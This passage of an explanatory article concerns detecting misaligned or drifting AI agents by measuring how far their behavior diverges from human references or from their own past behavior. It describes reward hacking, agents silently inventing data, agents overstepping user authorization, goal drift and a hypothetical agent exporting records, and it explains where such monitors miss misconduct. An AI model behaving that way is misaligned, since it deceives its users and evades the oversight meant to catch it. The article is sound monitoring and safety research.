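# Using divergence from human behavior to detect misaligned or drifting AI agents

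## Human references, misalignment and drift

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, with software tools or in some other environment, to complete a task. One way to monitor an agent is to compare its behavior with that of people doing the same job, or with its own earlier behavior, and flag any differences. This avoids the need for someone to judge every action, but differences can have harmless causes. An agent may work differently from people because it is pursuing the wrong goal or because it has found a better way to do the task.

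Suppose a hypothetical agent maintains an office's records. Human clerks doing this job spend 70% of their actions reading records, 25% editing them and 5% deleting them, while the agent spends 60% reading, 25% editing and 15% deleting. The agent therefore deletes 100 more records per thousand actions than the clerks would. Those might be duplicates that the clerks never had time to clear, in which case the agent is doing the job better than they did. They could also be the only copies of old complaints. The action counts are the same in both cases, so any distance measure computed from them is also the same.

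The agent could also act differently from the clerks because its workload is different. A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which an agent or a person chooses actions in each situation. Suppose the clerks' policy is to delete every duplicate record and nothing else, and duplicates come up in 5% of the situations they meet. If the agent follows the same policy on an old backlog where duplicates come up 15% of the time, it will delete three times as often as the clerks. The 70-25-5 split reflects both the clerks' policy and their workload.

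Telling these cases apart requires looking at trajectories. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of situations and actions in one run of a task. For example, the agent opens a record, searches for the same name, finds a duplicate with a later date, and deletes the older copy. A count of deletions would not distinguish this run from one in which the agent deletes the same number of records without ever opening them. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that analysis of deployed language models in general should cover the whole interaction rather than a single answer, because prompts, responses and feedback all depend on what came before.

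The clerks' side of the comparison is the human reference, the record or model of human conduct that the agent is compared with. Which people should supply it and whether they did the job well are large, separate questions.

### Misalignment and reward hacking

Misalignment is the pursuit of something other than what an agent's developers or users intended, but published definitions differ on whether the word describes conduct or goals. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a think-tank primer, defines it as behavior that diverges from what developers or users intended. That includes both a chatbot that advises someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash and one that lies to further a deeper goal. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, instead describes systems whose goals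 conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society.

The difference matters for monitoring because a monitor records behavior, and its operators have to infer the goals. If the records agent misreads a date and deletes the wrong file, its behavior has diverged from what the office wanted, but it was still trying to keep good records. The log entry would look the same if the agent had deleted that file on purpose. A purpose shows up, if at all, as a pattern over many actions, so monitors of this kind track frequencies and trajectories and mostly ignore single mistakes.

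Training can cause misalignment through a well-known problem called reward hacking. Developers often train an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's policy to earn more of a numerical reward. What they care about (the true reward) is often hard to measure, so they train on a stand-in (the proxy reward). Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts a case in which researchers trained a policy to grab a ball with a claw, using human supervisors' judgments as the reward. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, and the supervisors rewarded it because this looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

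The office could create the same problem itself. Suppose it scores the records agent by how few records carry an error flag. Correcting a record removes the flag, but so does deleting the record, usually with less work. A policy that deletes flagged records would therefore score very well. Clerks who know what the flags are for don't clear them that way, so the hack would show up as more deletions than in the human reference, but so would a thorough clean-up of duplicates.

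### Unlike people, or unlike its earlier self

Drift is change in an agent's behavior over time, whether harmful or not. The neutral sense needs some defending, because authors often build the verdict into the word. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, defines agent drift as progressive degradation of behavior, decision quality and coordination, so that an agent which learned to do its job better could not, by definition, have drifted. (Rath's estimate that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions comes from simulated workflows, not from agents at work.)

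Other authors use the word for distance from an instruction. Arike and colleagues, in a *Technical Report* (2025) on language-model agents, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal its instructions gave it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reused their test, a simulated fund in which the agent has orders to maximize profit while messages press it to favor low emissions instead. They score drift at each step as

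drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that serve the rival goal) / total budget

The score is 0 when all the money serves the assigned goal, 0.5 when it is split evenly, and 1 when it all serves the rival goal. The formula does not compare the agent's behavior with its earlier behavior, so an agent that bought the wrong stocks at the first step and never sold them would score 1 throughout, even though its behavior never changed.

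Menon and colleagues found that all the models they tested except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. They then had the stronger models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already strayed. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally continued in the wrong direction from the moment they took over. A monitor that compared either model with its own earlier behavior in that run would have had no good behavior to use as a baseline.

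*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" even more loosely. It studies agents that overstep what a user authorized, and it runs each task four times to measure how persistent the overstepping is. Where a model overstepped on a task at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of the runs, which is closer to a stable habit than to change over time. NIST, the US standards agency, combines drift and misalignment in a single question when it describes one category of monitoring for deployed AI: "Does the system continue to work as intended?" The question covers both whether the system's behavior has changed and whether it is what was intended, but a system that has never worked as intended may not have changed at all.

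So it helps to ask separately whether the agent differs from people and whether it differs from its earlier self. The records agent can illustrate all four combinations of answers if we hold the clerks' deletions at 5% of their actions.

| Deletions in month 1 | Deletions in month 6 | Unlike the clerks now? | Unlike its earlier self? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | No | No | The agent clears duplicates at the clerks' pace |
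| 15% | 15% | Yes | No | The agent has deleted flagged records since its first day, to improve its score |
| 15% | 5% | No | Yes | The agent used to delete records it should have archived; clearer instructions put that right |
| 5% | 15% | Yes | Yes | A note the agent saved in month 3 leads it to treat old complaints as duplicates |

An office that compares the agent only with its own history will get an alarm about the agent that improved and none about the agent that was misaligned from the start. Comparing only with the clerks will miss the improvement but flag the agent that was misaligned from the start. Using both comparisons catches more, but it doesn't settle whether something is wrong, because each row could have another explanation. An agent whose deletion rate rises from 5% to 15% may have learned to recognize duplicates that the clerks overlook. An agent that matches the clerks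 at 5% in both months may be deleting the wrong 5%.

Quality engineers dealt with a similar confusion decades ago. *Statistics in the Laboratory*, a column in the trade magazine American Laboratory, adapts a 1983 pamphlet by the statistician Don Wheeler, who insisted that whether a process is steady and whether its product meets specifications are independent questions. A steady process can consistently turn out bad product, and an erratic one can turn out product that still passes. The column calls the second case the brink of chaos, and managers do nothing about it because nothing seems broken. The parallel with agents fails in one respect, because a specification states what is acceptable, whereas the clerks' 5% is only what the clerks happen to do.

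Comparing an agent with its earlier self is complicated because the model behind a name may change while the name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several such cases. In one, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a model name that the provider can redirect to updated versions, and the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. In another, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked the same version the same thing again, the answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other, so any claim of drift has to show a change larger than this kind of background variation.

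The cause of a change can also lie outside the model. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a system with six specified personas whose developers moved it to a new programming environment. Afterwards, three of the six had been replaced with personas that nobody had specified, apparently by an AI assistant in that environment. An agent's memory is another source of change. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of 695 failures between people and agents, attributes 56 of them to behavior that drifted over repeated use. Of those, 43 involved agents with relatively little autonomy, whose behavior shifted mostly because of what they had retained from earlier exchanges. The saved note in the last row of the table is an example of this kind of failure.

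### Where the approach comes from

The oldest source of this approach is factory quality control. Shewhart (1931), working at Bell Telephone Laboratories, asked in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* how much the quality of a mass-produced article may vary and still count as controlled. He answered that a phenomenon is controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. The book's first illustration is handwriting. When a person writes the letter a repeatedly, no two match, but they all stay within a certain range. Another person's a's also stay within a range, and anyone can tell the two sets apart. Each writer is under control despite differing from the other, so the example already contains the distinction between being unlike others and being unlike oneself.

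Shewhart's tool was the control chart, a plot of measurements over time with limits that trigger an alarm. According to MacTutor, a history-of-mathematics archive, the time order is the essential feature, since statisticians before Shewhart usually lumped their measurements together. Lumping can hide drift. If the records agent's deletions average 10% over six months, they may have stayed at 10% throughout or climbed from 5% to 15%.

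Computer security has a related method. Dorothy Denning's 1987 model of intrusion detection keeps a historical profile of each user, compares new activity with it, updates it when necessary and reports anomalies. Separate rules are used to detect misuse. This separation was sensible because unusual activity, such as a payroll clerk logging in at midnight, may not be wrong, and an act can be forbidden even if people do it often.

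Comparing trained policies is a more recent approach. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents sometimes switched abruptly to behavior that raised the proxy reward and sharply lowered the true one. They noted that operators may rarely or never observe the true reward in traffic control or epidemic response, so they proposed comparing policies' actions instead. Their detector judged each policy by how far its choices of action differed from those of a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The trusted policy was itself a small or medium-sized trained network rather than a record of human behavior, so a departure from it is not necessarily a departure from what people do.

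Security companies now apply to AI agents the behavioral profiles they first built for employees. Securonix's *AEBA* lists these warning signs: an agent suddenly retrieves far more data than usual, opens unfamiliar repositories, uses tools it rarely touches or works at odd times. Exabeam's *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise* claims that its product detects behavioral drift across workflows that include both people and agents, and SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026) reports that Exabeam has extended it to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, not evidence that the profiles catch misaligned agents. Exabeam itself says that an agent misusing its access may take only authorized actions that each look normal but together cause harm, which is a reason to doubt that the profiles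 would catch it.

*Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar opinion column by an Exabeam security executive, points out that an employee online at 3 am may deserve a second look, but an agent can legitimately run all night and call dozens of services within seconds. The column therefore recommends asking whether activity is unusual for that particular agent as well as whether it is unusual for a human. This is surely right about working hours. But a profile built only from the agent's own past would treat deleting flagged complaints as normal if the agent had done it since its first day.

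## Whose behavior serves as the reference

The records office could build its reference by recording three clerks for a month, gathering data on every competent clerk it can find, training a model to imitate clerks, or writing down how a good clerk should behave. It could also use the agent's own logs from a month that a supervisor checked and approved. What an alarm means depends on which reference the office chooses.

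| Reference | What a departure means | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of particular workers | The agent did something these workers did not do | Other good workers would have done the same |
| The spread of a competent population | The agent acted outside the range of good workers | It found a method that nobody uses yet |
| A model trained to imitate people | The agent did something the model rates as unlikely | The model imitates people badly |
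| A written standard | The agent broke a rule or fell below a required level | The rule does not fit the case |
| The agent's own approved record | The agent, or its workload, has changed since the approval | The agent has improved |

An agent usually breaches a written standard only by doing worse than the standard requires. In a comparison with recorded behavior, doing better also counts as divergence.

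### The same sixteen tasks, done by people and agents

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded particular workers and compared agents with them. They used O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, to identify five skills that matter in 287 occupations involving computers: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They then chose 16 tasks that use these skills, such as checking attendance data and designing a company's landing page. For each task, they hired three professionals through the freelancing site Upwork and let them use any software they liked.

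Four agent set-ups did the same tasks as the humans: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source framework OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. This produced 112 trajectories, 48 from humans and 64 from agents. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. The figures for their quality and speed are therefore out of date, but the difficulties of comparing agents with people remain.

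A raw recording consisted of mouse and keyboard actions, with a screenshot for each. To turn these recordings into comparable workflows, Wang and colleagues first merged runs of key presses and scrolls, because the recorder had logged every letter as a separate action. A program then compared successive screenshots pixel by pixel and marked a boundary wherever the picture changed sharply, as when a worker switched from a browser to a code editor. Zooming in on a page also changes the picture, so a language model rejoined neighboring segments that belonged to the same piece of work. The model then described each segment's goal in words and grouped the segments under larger goals, up to the whole task. For example, widening columns, bolding a header and adding borders became a single formatting step.

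To compare two workflows, a language model paired up their steps and the researchers corrected the pairing. This gave two measures:

matching steps = matched steps in both workflows / all steps in both workflows

order preservation = matched steps that keep their order / all matched steps

If a clerk's workflow has five steps, an agent's has four, and three steps in each match steps in the other, the first measure is (3 + 3) / (5 + 4), or 67%.

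The paper mainly reports that human and agent workflows share 83.0% of their steps and keep them in the same order 99.8% of the time. Its appendix reports a lower match of 74.6% across all human-agent pairs, compared with 83.5% between two humans and 70.2% between two agents. The match between agents that reached the end of the task and people who worked without AI was 84.4%, about the same as between two people. Much of the apparent difference between agents and people therefore came from agents that got stuck, which is a sign of incompetence rather than a different goal.

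Wang and colleagues also compared the smaller steps inside the broad steps that had matched, and there the resemblance mostly disappeared. Agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while people worked in visual tools such as Excel, PowerPoint and Figma. Agents matched people on 34.9% of the smaller steps when the people also wrote programs, but on only 7.1% when they did not. Divergence measured on these smaller steps would therefore mostly reflect the agent's use of code.

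Some agents also invented data. In one task, an agent that could not read images of bills put plausible made-up figures in a spreadsheet without saying so. In another, an agent had trouble reading company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. The workflows could hide such conduct because agents rarely said they had deviated. The description of a step often just repeated the user's instruction, such as to write a script that extracts data from receipts, when the agent had invented the entries. That step could then match the corresponding step of an honest worker.

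On the automated checks of the finished work, people scored 84.6% on average and agents 47.3%. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 for OpenHands on GPT-4o and $2.39 on Claude Sonnet 4. Differences this large make speed and cost useless as warning signs when agents are compared with people, because every agent would be flagged.

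### What counts as one action

Even after merging had removed 83.2% of the recorded human actions, the average human trajectory contained 981.1 actions, about 29 times the agent average of 33.8. Wang and colleagues explain that one human typing action might contain a short phrase, while one agent typing action might contain an entire file. People also switch more often between typing and clicking.

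At the records office, a deletion rate of 5% or 15% is only comparable between the clerks and the agent if their actions are the same size. A clerk might take four actions to delete one record: open it, read it, click "delete" and confirm. That would make the clerk's deletion rate 25% of actions. An agent could delete 400 records with one command, so its rate might be tiny. The office would do better to count records deleted per hundred records handled.

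The logs may also contain different kinds of information. Wang and colleagues had a full list of OpenHands' actions, but ChatGPT Agent and Manus showed only explanations and screenshots, so the researchers had to guess what those agents did. An office that buys an agent from an outside supplier could have the same problem.

Comparing behavior at several levels of detail is one way around the mismatch. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels each recording at four levels: the physical inputs, what each input does in the interface, the method it belongs to (such as editing a document) and the overall goal. The recordings cover 30 tasks done by eight sighted people, eight blind people and an agent in two conditions, one of them using a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. One measure, pattern similarity,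 counts how often each label and each run of two or three labels occurs in two recordings, then scores how similar the counts are, up to 100.

At the level of inputs, the agent without a screen reader scored 42.8 against sighted people, who scored 86.2 against one another. At the level of methods, the scores were 73.5 and 76.8. The same agent therefore looks very unlike sighted people when inputs are compared, but almost as similar to them as they are to one another when methods are compared.

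A monitor that uses only the higher level ignores the harmless differences, but it loses other information too. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could tell which of the 18 sources (16 people and two agent conditions) had produced a recording. For the agents' recordings, it was right 83.3% of the time using the labels for what each input does, and 20.0% using the higher-level methods. If the methods no longer show who did the work, they may not show much about how an agent did it either, since a method such as "edit a document" covers both correcting a record and falsifying it.

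Some differences remained at the top level. The agents usually reached the same main goal as people but left out side goals, such as looking for help or closing extra windows. The agent without a screen reader pursued 45 distinct goals across its recordings, compared with 86 for sighted people. A monitor that only checks for unusual actions can easily miss such omissions.

### When people disagree, make mistakes or use AI

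The professionals in Wang and colleagues' study matched one another on 83.5% of steps, so roughly one step in six had no counterpart in the other person's work. An agent's score of 74.6% should be compared with that figure, because an agent that scored 100% would be more like each person than they are like each other. But three workers per task give only three pairs to compare, which is weak evidence of how widely good workers vary.

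Disagreement also depends on the task. The share of steps on which people and agents matched ranged from 90.0% in engineering to 72.1% in design, where the researchers could not distinguish the result from their chance level of 50%. A design agent's departure from one designer's workflow is therefore very weak evidence of misalignment or drift.

People using the same method can also need very different numbers of actions. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues describe three screen reader users who converted the same kind of file in a spreadsheet program. One knew a shortcut and needed 42 actions, another needed 70, and the third went through the menu item by item and needed 100. Across all the tasks, navigating the interface made up 70.8% of blind people's actions and 39.7% of sighted people's. An office monitor based only on recordings of sighted clerks would flag a competent blind colleague.

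Averaging does not solve this. Suppose one clerk archives every duplicate and never deletes records, while another deletes 10% of the records handled. Their average is 5%, but an agent that deletes 5% behaves like neither clerk. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, similarly warns that comparisons with human drivers in aggregate can mask important differences, because people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

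Human workers also get things wrong. The professionals in Wang and colleagues' study scored only 71.5% on the computation tasks. If a reference includes failed work, an agent that fails in the same way will look normal. So will an agent that copies misconduct in the reference, such as clerks clearing error flags by deleting the flagged records. The office could remove the misconduct from its reference, but someone would have to judge the clerks' actions, and the comparison was meant to avoid that kind of work. Still, this would be less work than judging everything the agent does from then on.

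Records of human work increasingly contain the work of AI. In Wang and colleagues' study, 24.5% of the human workflows involved AI tools. Unaided workers matched each other on 84.0% of steps. People who used AI for particular steps matched unaided workers on 76.8%, but those who gave it the whole task matched them on only 40.3%, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging instead. *Kolab* (2026), a study of professionals working alongside agents, found that in most fields people usually kept the agents' output unchanged. The share they kept unchanged ranged from 57% in legal work to 79% in the sciences and in computing and mathematics. An employer who collects a human reference today may therefore be comparing a new agent partly with an older one, whose faults would count as normal human behavior.

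### The careful and competent driver

Regulators of self-driving cars have had to choose which human drivers to use as a reference. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The people it consulted agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use.

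The British government's draft safety principles, set out in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), use the careful and competent driver as the reference. The government considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted, or capable but careless. The final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules that also require driverless systems to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

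There is no settled definition of this driver, though. The British government asked for evidence, but no clear definition emerged, according to its consultation paper. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a fairly concrete version, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Shortly before the UN vote, Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). They could compare the car with a reference driver or check it for particular behaviors.

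Britain based its own draft principles on behaviors, such as anticipating hazards, keeping control and adapting to the weather. It decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because early deployments would be too small to show whether a car had met it. Under the draft, any data used to compare a car with human drivers should come from similar places and circumstances, and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. The records office would have to do the same filtering with its clerks. Filtering is easier for drivers because a detailed traffic code existed long before anyone needed a reference driver.

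The alternative is to specify the reference driver in numbers. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes the careful and competent driver model in UN Regulation 157, an earlier set of rules for automated lane keeping. The modeled driver first lifts a foot off the accelerator, which slows the car at 0.4 m/s², and then brakes at up to 7.59 m/s². Braking builds up at 12.65 m/s³, so it reaches full strength in about 0.6 seconds. A simpler model based on the same regulation waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². Another, the Fuzzy Safety Model, can respond with gentle braking alone. A car that brakes early and gently would resemble the Fuzzy Safety Model and diverge from the other two, but it would be no less safe.

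A reference model can also have precise numbers and still be inaccurate. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) examined the two driver models in an annex to Regulation 157 and concluded that such models need substantial improvement before they are used in regulations. The current ones have no component that properly reflects how urgent a situation is, and the paper calls for testing them against real near-crashes. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, adds that an overly cautious reference driver can make a car less useful for getting around.

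### Learning the reference from recordings

Researchers can also train a model to drive as people do. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained a policy on 30 minutes of recorded driving from 200 traffic scenes. They used behavioral cloning, which means the policy learned to predict the recorded driver's acceleration and steering at each moment. It reached 97–99% accuracy on individual actions. But when it controlled every vehicle in those same scenes, 13.1% of the vehicles left the road and 14.0% collided, since small errors can lead a car into situations that the recordings don't cover.

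The recordings were imperfect too. Cornelisse and Vinitsky inferred the drivers' actions from the vehicles' positions, and replaying those actions sent more than 12% of vehicles off the road. Bad driving and errors in the reconstruction may both have contributed. They also took actions only from the vehicles that carried the recording sensors, because their positions were more accurate. These were autonomous vehicles, so the reference may not fully reflect human driving.

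They then trained new agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching a destination and a small penalty for departing from the cloned policy. In the same 200 scenes, only 3.5% of these agents' vehicles left the road and 3.0% collided. The agents had learned to avoid many of the cloned policy's mistakes. A monitor that used the cloned policy as the standard of good driving would have scored those corrections as faults.

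In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021), researchers trained a published driver model on each of 3,279 human lane changes and then ran it in the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest. An office that wants to use an imitation of its clerks as a reference should first test the imitation on clerical work.

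### Situations with no human record

A model that imitates people well may still be wrong about new situations. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) checked for this with a driver model adjusted by hand until it reproduced human behavior in two emergencies: a conflict with the vehicle ahead, and an oncoming vehicle entering the driver's lane. The paper then compared the model, with its settings unchanged, to people in a third emergency, where another vehicle turned into the driver's path at an intersection. This check requires recordings of people in the new situation, even if only in a simulator.

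No such recording is possible for some of what an AI system does. The British principles require a self-driving car to operate only within the limits it was designed for and to have a strategy for when it may exceed them. Those limits include the limits of its driving software, for which human drivers provide no direct comparison. Similarly, no clerk has ever checked 40,000 records for duplicates in one night, so if the agent does, records of the clerks' work cannot show whether it did the job in a normal way.

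The agent's own approved record is more useful here because it comes from the same tools, in the same log format, with actions of the same size. It can also include work that no person has ever done. Its weakness is that the approval process can miss bad actions. If 20 of those 40,000 records are wrongful deletions of old complaints and a supervisor samples 200, there is about a 90% chance that the sample contains none of them, in which case the deletions become part of the reference.

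## Measuring the distance from human behavior

To compare an agent with people, a monitor first reduces each run of a task to features, the properties it counts or measures. It then calculates a distance between the agent's features and those in the human reference data. The choice of features can change the result more than the choice of distance formula.

### Choosing what to compare

The simplest features are tool counts, such as the records agent's 60-25-15 split. They are easy to collect but ignore the order of steps. Counting pairs of consecutive actions recovers some of that order. If clerks always search for a duplicate before deleting a record and an agent skips the search, the pair "open, then delete" appears throughout the agent's log but never in the clerks'.

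Some agents do nearly everything by writing code, so the names of their tools reveal little. A monitor can instead compare text, such as the agent's messages and notes, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, but "deleted the duplicate complaint" and "deleted the original complaint" may well get similar lists too. The text can also hide misconduct, as it did when agents in Wang and colleagues' study invented data.

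Of all the features, outcomes are closest to what the office cares about. The office could count how many old complaints survive, or how often staff fail to find a record they need. Measuring outcomes ignores harmless differences in working method, but outcomes can appear too late to prevent damage, and someone has to know which ones to measure.

### From likelihood ratios to distances

Most common distances start from the likelihood ratio, the agent's probability of taking an action divided by the human probability of taking it. In the records example, the ratio is 0.15/0.05 = 3 for a deletion, 1 for an edit and 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for a read. If the office finds an unsigned log that either the agent or a clerk produced, each deletion in it triples the odds that it was the agent. Each read lowers those odds slightly, so about seven reads cancel out one deletion.

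KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio:

KL(agent‖human) = sum over actions of agent's probability × ln(agent's probability / human probability)

For the records agent, this is

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.70) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.25) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.05) = −0.092 + 0 + 0.165 ≈ 0.072 nats

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains KL divergence as the evidence we would expect to get that the agent produced the actions, if it did. KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. At 0.072 nats per action, about 64 independent actions bring the expected evidence to odds of 100 to 1.

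Swapping the two distributions gives KL(human‖agent), the evidence we would expect if a clerk produced the log. In this example, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.15), or about 0.053 nats. The two numbers differ because KL(agent‖human) averages over the agent's actions, while KL(human‖agent) averages over the clerks' actions.

Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two distributions equally. It is the average of their KL divergences from their half-and-half mixture, which here is 65% reading, 25% editing and 10% deleting. Those divergences are 0.013 and 0.017, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.015 nats. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

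Hellinger distance is also symmetric, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

Hellinger distance = √(1 − sum over actions of √(agent's probability × human probability))

For the records agent it is about 0.12.

### Why the direction matters

Another hypothetical agent copies the clerks in 99% of its actions but uses the other 1% to export records to an outside server, which no clerk ever does. Yet another never deletes anything but keeps the clerks' ratio of reading to editing.

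| | Deletes 15% instead of 5% | Exports records 1% of the time | Never deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(agent‖human) | 0.072 | infinite | 0.051 |
| KL(human‖agent) | 0.053 | 0.010 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| Hellinger | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

KL(agent‖human) is infinite for the exporting agent because clerks never export, so a single export is enough to tell its log from a clerk's. KL(human‖agent) is tiny for the same agent because a clerk's log looks much like the 99% of the agent's logs that contain no exports. The symmetric measures rank the exporting agent as the most human of the three agents, although the office would most want to know about that one.

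A monitor meant to catch actions that people would not take should use KL(agent‖human). An office could also calculate KL(human‖agent), which is better for finding omissions, such as the side goals that computer-use agents tended to skip in Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' recordings.

An infinite distance may mean only that the recordings were too short. Three clerks who exported nothing in a month may still export occasionally. The usual fix is to give every unseen action a small probability, but the result then depends on the probability chosen. If the office assumes that clerks export once in 10,000 actions, the exporting agent's KL(agent‖human) is 0.036, half that of the agent with the extra deletions. If the office assumes once in a million, the exporting agent's figure is 0.082, which is higher than the other agent's.

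Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prefer χ² (chi-squared) divergence because it reacts more strongly to actions that are very unlikely under the reference. It is the average of the likelihood ratio itself over the agent's actions, minus 1. Changing the assumed rate of exports from one in 10,000 to one in a million roughly doubles the KL divergence, but raises the χ² divergence from about 1 to about 100. This sensitivity is useful if the office has good evidence that exports are so rare, but if the office guessed the rate, the score depends mostly on that guess.

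The choice of features affects all of these measures, even when the agent's behavior stays the same. Merging two kinds of action never increases the distance and often reduces it. If the office counts edits and deletions together as "changes", the records agent's KL divergence from the clerks falls from 0.072 to 0.023. If the office instead separates deletions of duplicates from deletions of unique records, and only the agent deletes unique records, the divergence becomes infinite.

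Splitting actions too finely, though, adds noise. An agent with exactly the clerks' policy would still show some distance in any finite log. Even if the office knew the clerks' frequencies exactly, this distance would average about (k − 1)/2n nats for n actions of k kinds. For 1,000 actions, that is 0.001 with three kinds of action but about 0.025 with 50, which is a third of the real difference between the records agent and the clerks.

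### Small differences in choices, large differences in results

The distances so far compare choices of action, but an agent's choices also determine which situations it meets next, so small differences can build up. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a policy that gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy was trained on a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it tended to give slightly less than a trusted policy did. The two policies looked almost the same at any one decision, but under the trained policy the patient's typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range.

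To capture such effects, Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures. An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each combination of situation and action over whole trajectories:

occupancy(s, a) = (1 − γ) × expected sum over steps t of γ^t × (1 if the policy is in situation s and takes action a at step t, otherwise 0)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the occupancies add up to 1. The occupancy measure is therefore a probability distribution, so all the distances above apply to it. In the insulin case, it includes the glucose levels the patient reaches, so the distance between the two policies is large.

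Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the problem is general. Their proof uses a toy environment with a good situation and a bad one that the policy can never leave. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, suppose the trusted policy moves from the good situation to the bad one with probability 1% at each step, and another policy does so with probability 2%. The KL divergence between their action distributions in the good situation is only 0.004 nats. But of the discounted time the policies spend in these two situations, the trusted policy spends half in the bad one and the other policy spends two-thirds. As γ approaches 1 and both probabilities shrink in proportion to 1 − γ, the divergence approaches zero while the shares of time stay about the same.

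If the proxy reward favors the bad situation, a penalty on the distance between choices can be too weak to keep a policy out of it. By the theorem, for any such penalty there is an environment where a policy does better on the penalized proxy reward but worse on the true reward. The theorem covers KL, Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and χ², so switching among them does not help.

The distance between choices and the distance between occupancy measures are equal when a chatbot gives one answer to one prompt, because it cannot influence which prompt it gets. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two distances to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations, as most agents that an office would want to monitor do.

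Occupancy measures are harder to calculate, because nobody can list every situation an agent might meet. Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish one policy's situations and actions from the other's. An optimal classifier outputs the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two occupancy measures, and averaging that output over the agent's logged situations and actions gives the KL divergence. They used this method to penalize distance between occupancy measures during training, which generally worked better than penalizing differences in choices. For the records office, the classifier would need enough examples of the clerks' situations as well as their actions, and many sections of an unfamiliar archive might look unlike anything the clerks had handled.

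### What a small distance guarantees

The best-known guarantee comes from the quantilizer, a design for a cautious agent that Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. A maximizer chooses the action with the highest expected score. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions people might take by expected score, keeps the top-scoring fraction q of the human distribution, and chooses at random from that fraction, in proportion to how often people choose each action. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best-scoring tenth of what people do, and with q = 1, it imitates them.

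Suppose clerks can clear error flags from a batch of 100 records in four ways. Correcting records one at a time clears 20 flags in the available time, correcting them in groups clears 60, and merging duplicates first clears 80. Deleting the flagged records clears all 100 but destroys 50 complaints the office needed. Clerks delete the records 1% of the time.

| | One at a time | In groups | Merge first | Delete | Average flags cleared | Average complaints lost |
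|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 38.2 | 0.5 |
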